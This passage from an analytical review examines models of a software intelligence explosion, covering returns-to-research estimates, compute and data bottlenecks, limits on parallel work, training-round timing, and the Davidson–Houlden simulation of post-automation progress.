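Both kinds of progress must therefore be fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Suppose that, as software quality A rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). In the notation of the growth equation, a software intelligence explosion then requires both:

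λη > β  and  λμ / (1 − σ) > β

Research output eventually grows only as fast as the slower of the two allows. In this model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if their share of tasks shrinks quickly enough. Kwa's test, a × v > β, is the second condition with σ set to 0.

Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a return that must exceed 1, so that growth rates from recent years can stand in for the unknown exponents:

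efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The first is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. Tadepalli combines several conflicting estimates of efficiency growth into a central estimate of 0.92 a year. These rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means a 2.5-fold increase each year. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

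### From time horizons to capability returns

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast the human share is shrinking. Tadepalli assumes that the time a task takes a skilled person measures its difficulty, that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that tasks count in proportion to the hours they take. Tadepalli also assumes that the lengths of the longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

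With a Pareto tail, every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli estimates the tail exponent, k, at 1.31, which makes that fraction about 60%. If an eight-hour horizon left 30% of the work to people, a 16-hour horizon would leave 12%.

METR's data since 2023 have the horizon doubling every 131 days, a rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of this growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more training computation. Only the algorithmic part counts here, because the stock of chips is fixed. The capability returns are therefore:

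(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

where 0.39 is 1 − σ. In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. The median was only 2.01, because the ranges for σ and k extend much further below their central values than above them. For efficiency returns the interval was 0.45 to 2.52.

Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the simulation's draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so they are the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is only a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

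The Pareto step is the weakest part of the capability estimate. It uses the times people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks, and only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours, the point where the fitted tail begins. If the tail were Pareto, k would be about the same wherever the fit started, but Tadepalli's alternative fits show that it is not. The last two columns below show the capability returns recalculated for each fit.

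| Data and starting point | Tasks in the tail | k | Capability returns, σ = 0.61 | Capability returns, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| METR tasks over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| METR tasks over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.45 | 1.3 |
| Open-source developers' tasks over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The returns stay above 1 in every row with a σ of 0.61, but fall below 1 in two of the four rows under Amdahl's law. The steep tail may also come from how the data were collected. METR's suite contains 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but only five have measured times, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. The developers had been asked to submit tasks of two hours or less. AI research also includes projects that last months. If those make up much of the work, the real tail is longer, k is lower and a longer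 horizon automates less.

The length of a task may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software tasks when it can check its own results and keep trying, while poor judgement limits it on many other tasks. METR scores its test tasks automatically, so they resemble the tasks where AI can check its results. AI's ability also doesn't stop sharply at a certain task length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) analysed thousands of workers' ratings of AI on tasks from many occupations. The length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months, but the rate at which AI fell short of an average worker's quality took 2.3 to 3.1 years to halve. If AI research is similar, the human share of the work could shrink slowly even while the time horizon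 grows rapidly.

The two models differ on how fast that share shrinks. Kwa assumes that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that rate, the share in Kwa's model would eventually halve every 5 to 14 months. With Tadepalli's central values, it halves every 3.3 months.

Anthropic's records allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The remainder therefore fell from 99% to 74%, an annual rate of about 0.7, compared with the 2.5 that Tadepalli's figures imply. A rate of 0.7 would lower the capability returns to 0.96. On a logistic curve, however, the human share shrinks slowly at first. If Anthropic's figures lie on such a curve, AI will be completing 99% of the work by about April 2027. Two observations from one company cannot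 show whether the decline follows a constant rate or a logistic curve, and the figures omit work that AI could do but did not complete on its own.

These doubts can lower the 49% much more than they can raise it. If capability returns were certain to exceed 1, the share would rise only to 56%, because efficiency would still fall short in the other draws. If capability returns were below 1, the share would drop to zero.

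### When the easy improvements run out

Models built on an automation share assume that research keeps supplying the same mix of tasks, so automating part of it raises the speed of progress permanently. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them. An AI picks faster but reaches only a fraction h, on the lower branches. The fraction of apples still on the tree is:

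h × e^(−(human search + AI search)) + (1 − h) × e^(−human search)

Each search term is spending multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. If h is 60%, AI search alone can clear at most 60% of the tree, however much is spent on it. Progress jumps when a new AI arrives and returns to the human pace once the lower branches are bare. A second copy of the same AI adds little, since it reaches the same apples as the first.

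Some evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a human-invented training method called Muon cut the time by 21%, while two changes contributed by AI systems saved about 1% each. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a similar model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Karpathy had not found those improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Both examples predate most of the rise in autonomous work at Anthropic.

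A run of such jumps could still become an explosion. Cunningham and Shetty say this requires each doubling of an AI's time horizon to bring enough new improvements within reach to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain to be found.

Cunningham and colleagues directly estimate how much research productivity rises as AI improves, without using the automation share. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. This is compatible with Tadepalli's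 results, because the 9% is an estimate of the feedback loop today, while people still do much of the research, and Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading if current trends continue until people do very little of it.

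## Limits set by experiments, data and the time each round takes

Besides researchers, AI research needs chips for experiments, data to train on, and time for each training run to finish. The basic growth equation omits all three, and Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments and training out of the model behind the 49% figure. A shortage of any of the three could prevent an explosion that the equation predicts.

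Cunningham and colleagues represent a shortage as a weak link in the feedback loop. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. For example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 1.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Progress accelerates if the strength exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and a lack of chips for experiments cuts the second elasticity from 1.5 to 0.5, the strength falls to 0.4 and progress slows down. Progress can therefore accelerate while inputs are plentiful, then slow down once one of them runs short.

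### When labour and computing power are complements

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't supply more chips for their experiments. The researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and running them at a smaller scale. Or their ideas might still need large tests, and untested ideas would pile up for lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the possibility that a shortage of compute will hold back progress one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

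Whitfill and Wu build it into the growth equation by replacing research labour with a combination of labour, L, and computing power for research, K:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but between labour and computing power instead of between research tasks. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to software quality while K stays constant. The condition for explosive growth then depends on σ.

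| σ | Effect of ever more labour on research input | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (complements) | Rises to a ceiling | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Rises without limit, but less than in proportion | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Above 1 (substitutes) | Eventually rises in proportion to labour | λ > β |

The last condition is the familiar r > 1. A negative β would mean ideas get easier to find as software improves, so even a fixed human workforce could produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, so in practice a σ below 1 rules out explosive growth.

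Limited computing power would still leave room for a large speed-up if σ were close to 1. If today's labour and computing power both count as 1, unlimited labour raises research input to γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its present level, where γ is the weight on computing power. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's budget, the ceiling is 1.5 times today's input at a σ of 0.5, 5 times at 0.8 and 38 times at 0.9.

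### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power should raise its ratio of computing power to staff by σ%. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

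In the first version of the model, the research input is raw computing power. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they could not easily replace it with labour. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

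Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the second version, but the first version's results are less stable. The estimate of 0.89 in the last row is slightly below the threshold of 1, but its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1 or more.

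The difference between the two versions matters more than the spread within either. A fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of frontier-sized experiments. Better algorithms do not raise that number, because they make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, the number of experiments stays constant while AI labour multiplies, which limits progress. If a given amount of raw computing power instead remains just as useful however large the frontier run becomes, labour can substitute for much of it.

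The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of computing power for training, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same value for every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A different constant ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could alter both.

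Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical argument for the second version. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change σ, yet it changes σ drastically. But their figure for research computing power is a third of their training figure, so training computation appears on both sides of the equation, and adding it could shift the estimate even if the first version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

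### Can research avoid large experiments?

Developers usually test an idea on a series of small models, then fit a curve to the results to predict how a full-scale model would perform. Whitfill and Wu account for this in the second version of their model with a multiplier, x. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run are as informative as full-size ones, x is 1,000 and a company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute.

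A high x speeds up research today, but as long as x is constant, the number of useful experiments stays fixed while labour grows. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn as much from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation plausible because researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs.

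Some improvements, however, barely show up in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, multiplied efficiency by 1.5 each year at small scale and by 2.5 at frontier scale. A team that tested only small models would have missed much of the gain. If the stock of chips were fixed, though, frontier runs would stop growing in raw computation, so researchers would no longer have to predict results at untried scales.

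Software progress can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an experiment only has to reproduce a particular level of capability, each doubling of training efficiency halves the compute required, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This saving disappears if the experiment needs a model as good as the newest one. Experiments with a fixed target, such as making an existing model more efficient to run, are therefore less limited by compute than experiments on how to build the next frontier model.

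AI researchers could also move towards work that needs little computing power. Chan and colleagues mention algorithmic progress that requires no experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a huge influx of cognitive labour could bring major theoretical progress even in fields that now depend heavily on physical experiments. But a company making this shift would have to give up some of its best-tested ways of improving AI, so progress per researcher might slow at first.

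AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the stock of chips is fixed, giving a larger share to AI labour eventually leaves less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to measure how well one replaces the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

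### Limits on data

Data affects a different step in the loop. Better algorithms speed up research only if they produce more capable AI, and a model without suitable training data may gain little from them. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write demonstrations for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for tasks that AI already does better than they do.

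Developers have partly replaced human data with automatic feedback. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. This method suits AI research better than most work because an AI can change a training algorithm, run it and measure the result, while feedback in biology is often slow, noisy or expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

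Data limits may do less to prevent an intelligence explosion than to determine which capabilities improve fastest. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep accelerating its own development. An AI could get rapidly better at optimising code and training methods while improving slowly at work that can't be checked automatically. A model with a single measure of capability can't represent this difference, so it might predict superhuman ability in every field from an acceleration in a few.

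### Work that cannot run in parallel

The exponent λ in the growth equation reduces the benefit of adding researchers, but at a λ of 0.7, a large enough workforce could still make progress arbitrarily fast. If software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, the equation implies that about 1.4 million times as many researchers could double it in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such workforce exists. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools could shorten the process. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let many engineers test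 changes at once. He calls such tools parallelisation technology and adds them to the growth equation as a cap:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the input that current tools can coordinate)

If a company can run a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until its coordination tools improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more gradual limit, based on a suggestion by Trammell. A growing workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so each additional researcher contributes less, until progress depends on experiments that must run one after another.

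The outcome depends on how quickly the cap rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds, and r above 1 produces an explosion. If it rises more slowly but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, only later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

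Trammell sees two reasons why the speed of AI research has a cap. Each step in a training run depends on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can shorten a single run only up to a point. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. AIs doing research can share code and notes instantly, so Trammell expects automation to raise the cap sharply at first. But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

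*AgentRxiv* (2025) offers a small example of duplicated effort. One automated laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, each trying to improve an AI system's accuracy, and reached 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. The three reached each level of accuracy sooner, but tripling the number of papers added only 1.6 percentage points, partly because the laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas before seeing each other's results. The easy improvements may also have been running out, which would have limited a single laboratory just as much. To separate the two effects, Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and amount of time. He notes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

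Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested the standard equation only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

### Why fixed rounds cannot reach infinity

Even with unlimited chips, data and coordination, each generation of AI takes time to build. Ord shows that this changes the mathematics of an explosion. He starts from a continuous equation:

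dA/dt = kA^p

The exponent p, which Ord calls r, equals 1 + λ − β, whereas the returns to research effort are λ/β. Both have a threshold of 1, but they usually differ above it. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.505, for example, p is about 1.20 and the returns to research effort are 1.39.

If p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the speed of progress is A². As in the earlier toy model that reached infinity at eight months, each doubling takes less time than the last: half a unit of time, then a quarter, then an eighth. A therefore passes every finite level before time 1, where its graph has a vertical asymptote. The same happens for every p above 1, although the date differs.

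This result assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Suppose instead that the AI improves only at the end of a round, by the same rule:

next A = A + A²

The values are now 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A has grown more than three-million-fold after five rounds, and its growth is far faster than exponential. But if every round takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date. This holds for any growth rule as long as rounds have a fixed or minimum length.

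An asymptote is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Suppose the first round lasts half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into one year, so A passes every finite level by the end of the year even if the gain per round stays fixed at 1.

Shrinking rounds are not enough by themselves, because they have to shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, although it grows slowly. The first thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. Ord's theorem combines the two requirements:

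A has a vertical asymptote if and only if all rounds together take a finite time and their gains add up to infinity.

Capability has a vertical asymptote only if the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. Meeting one requirement by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if the AI multiplies its capability by a huge factor every round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is an asymptote even if that round adds only 1/n to capability.

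Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this type in 1985. In his model, AI researchers design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the researchers work twice as fast afterward and need one year for the second, half a year for the third, and so on. Computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Because faster computers shorten the rounds, the result still holds after Ord's switch to discrete rounds.

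Most forecasts report the doubling time, but this cannot show whether growth is approaching an asymptote. If an AI improves by ever larger factors in rounds of fixed length, the doubling time shrinks towards zero but there is no asymptote. For example, if growth were 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, A would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching asymptote.

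Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that never failed at the benchmark's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but this would not imply unlimited intelligence, because the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Growth that falls into a slower mathematical category is not necessarily safe. Ord notes that an AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

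### Training runs that take months

Training a new model is the longest regular delay in AI development and can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues' worked example, in which growth becomes ten times faster within 17 months, omits this delay. By the ninth doubling, software quality doubles in about two weeks. If a company could apply its discoveries only by training a new model for three months, each model would have to be about 64 times better than the last to keep up that pace. During those months, the old model would still be doing the research.

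Better training methods can shorten the runs, but whatever part of an efficiency gain a company uses to finish sooner can't also go toward training a more capable model. If efficiency rises fourfold, a three-month run on the same chips yields four times as much effective compute as it did before, while cutting the run to six weeks reduces that gain to twofold. Ord credits Eth and Davidson with exploring how AI could keep shortening its own training this way, and he expects training time to reach a floor at some point.

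A minimum time per round would turn an explosion into very fast but steady exponential growth. Suppose the first round takes three months, each later one is 10% shorter, and software quality doubles every round. If nothing stopped the shortening, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that minimum after about 21 months. From then on, software quality doubles every month, a 4,096-fold improvement each year, until it nears some other limit. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate, then become a fast exponential, and then plateau.

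Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model through post-training or by making it cheaper to run. Ord estimates that a round of AI improvement can take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips.

The fastest rounds tend to have the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so its speed can at most double. Amdahl's law also applies, because a company could improve its post-training every week and still have to wait for the next large training run. Ord thinks it very unlikely that an AI could take off by repeatedly redesigning its surrounding software while the model stayed the same.

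Nobody has published direct evidence on how much AI progress can happen without new training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress can come from post-training and faster training. Ord suggests governments could require leading developers to report how long their rounds take, separately for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers. If most of the gains came from that later stage, three months would be a poor estimate of the generation time, and the continuous equations would remain a reasonable approximation for longer.

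## Simulating progress after full automation with fixed computing power

A forecast should cover how much total progress an acceleration would bring, as well as whether one would happen. An acceleration that soon reaches the limits of software might bring only a few years' worth of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the total with a model small enough to run by hand.

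Their simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They call such AI ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". The figure of 900 is a compromise, because a simulation starting with much weaker AI would begin with a slow build-up lasting years, when chip purchases would matter a lot, while one starting with much stronger AI would miss much of the explosion.

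In the simulation, the company's computing power stays constant after full automation, and nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks. Holding computing power constant makes the forecast conservative, but leaving out human delays makes it faster.

### The simulation loop

The model uses the growth equation with two inputs, AI labour and computing power for experiments. It sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 1, so a fixed stock of chips weakens the feedback loop but does not cap it. Davidson and Houlden include this weakening in r, so progress still accelerates when r is above 1. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

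Each pass through the loop covers one doubling:

software = 2 × software

time = time + doubling time

doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

r = r − (initial r / doublings from the start to the limit)

The first two lines record a doubling and the time it took, and the third sets how long the next doubling will take. The parameter p corresponds to λ in the growth equation. When p is 0.3, doubling the AI workforce speeds up progress by about 23%.

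The last line makes r fall steadily until it reaches zero at the limit of software, so every explosion eventually fades. Davidson and Houlden warn that this straight-line decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains need huge experiments, or they might stay high until software is close to its limit.

### Choosing the inputs

The Monte Carlo simulation draws four numbers for each run:

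| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in the pace of software progress when ASARA arrives. Five AI researchers who considered the same 900-fold increase in labour gave answers that imply about a 10-fold speed-up, or 28-fold when they estimated the sources of the gain separately. Another estimate, of 21-fold, draws on interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The researchers interviewed guessed how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down. The model's equation gives 30^0.3 × 30^0.5, or about 15, because it treats extra copies as less useful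 than extra speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

They start from the estimate of r for image recognition, which is 1.4. Allowing for more capable AI researchers and post-training improvements raises it to 4, and allowing for a fixed stock of chips lowers it to 1.7. They then subtract 0.5 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. The result, 1.2, is close to the original figure only because large adjustments nearly cancel.

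The value of p is based mostly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden calculate it by multiplying a λ of 0.6, for which they know of no good evidence, by an assumed weight of 0.5 for labour.

### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two steps, first from ASARA to the efficiency of human learning and then from there to the best possible software.

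They assume that developers train ASARA with 10^28 operations, compared with the human brain's roughly 10^24. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, or four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six. They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement beyond human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
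| A larger share of learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first range comes from applying a language-model sizing rule to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years. The brain may follow a quite different rule. Several of the other ranges are guesses by people with relevant expertise.

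The low estimates multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, each order of magnitude counts as a year of AI progress.

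Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 orders of magnitude, but this is not independent support for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, because it uses their range for the room above human learning and changes only the starting point. For comparison, the largest well-supported improvement in language-model training that Davidson and Houlden cite was about two orders of magnitude over three years, at the capability level of GPT-2. That figure measures the reduction in computation needed for an existing capability, whereas their estimate concerns how much more capability developers could get from the same computation, which may have more room to improve.

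### Converting software progress into total progress

The simulation's output is in doublings of software, but the headline results are in years of total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power each contributed half of recent progress. With computing power fixed, software must therefore improve at twice its recent rate to match the recent overall pace. To make three years of total progress in one year, software must make six years' worth of progress in that year.

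They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten this to six to allow for post-training improvements. They then halve it, because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. A year of software progress is thus four doublings, and a year of total progress is eight.

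A given software speed-up speeds up total progress more when the supply of chips keeps growing. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates that automated research without a software intelligence explosion would make software improve 3.3 times as fast as before. Computing power would still contribute its usual half, so total progress would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. With computing power fixed, the first term disappears and the figure is only about 1.65.

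### A run with the median inputs

At the median initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. The limit is 11 years of total progress away, which is 88 doublings. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 2^(−0.05), or about 97%, as long as the first. Meanwhile r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014. Repeating these steps gives:

| Doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling | Time elapsed | Total AI progress |
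|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 months | 1 year |
| 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 days | 5.0 months | 2 years |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 months | 3 years |
| 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 months | 4 years |

By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times, which amounts to 4.4 years of total progress. The second year adds only about 1.4 more years of progress.

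In the median case, most of this comes from the initial jump. If software progress had stayed at eight times its old pace, the first year would have brought four years of progress. The feedback loop raises the pace to almost 11 times the old one after about five months, then r drops below 1 and progress slows.

The count of 88 doublings depends on how one reads the paper, which treats a year of progress as four doublings of effective compute. If these were also doublings of software, the limit would be only 44 doublings away and the first year would bring just over three years of progress. That reading conflicts with the published results, because it would cap every run at eight years of total progress and some runs exceed ten.

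Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Input changed | First-year progress at its low value | First-year progress at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 year | 11 years |
| Distance to limits (6 or 16 years) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| p (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

With r at 3.6, software reaches its limit within the year. It doubles about every 19 minutes at its fastest, far quicker than anyone could train a new model. Davidson and Houlden test a version in which training must get shorter as progress speeds up, at the expense of some of the efficiency gains. This change shifts none of their main results by more than two percentage points. But this version sets no minimum training time, so it does not test whether a fixed time per model generation would stop the fastest runs.

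### The range of outcomes

Across all the simulated runs, large accelerations are common but extreme ones are not:

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say readers should trust at most one significant figure, so they report the first column as about 60% and 20%. For a sense of scale, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 model came three years after that. In the simulation, progress on this scale starts from AI that already matches human researchers.

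They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out thirty times as fast unless a major new paradigm emerges. Given its inputs, the simulation supports the first two judgements, but the third follows directly from an assumption. The model never places the limits of software more than 16 years of progress away, so no run can contain more progress than that.

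The ten-year result also depends on how ASARA arrives. If AI instead speeds up research gradually over five years before reaching full automation, the model's chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, nearly double the main estimate. The chance of at least three years of progress barely changes. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they use for this earlier starting point. They still call ten years of progress in one year "somewhat unlikely".

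Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also describes it as quite plausible that AI would rapidly surpass human experts once it had automated all AI research. It expresses less confidence that large numbers of such AIs could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years.

### Does the mathematics hide the guesswork?

When Davidson shared the paper online, one reader objected that its formal presentation made guesses look better supported than they were. The reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a 3 to 30 times improvement rather than 3 million times, since known physical laws hardly constrain the figure. People who saw only the headline forecast would probably overestimate the evidence for it.

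Davidson agreed that the range for the limits of software was too narrow and that readers could easily mistake the paper for firmer science than it was. He removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast and added warnings about guesswork. But he defended the simulation, replying that the model is only four lines long and that writing it out lets others see what the guesses imply and substitute their own. Dropping the calculation would have made the forecast worse and left the inputs just as uncertain.

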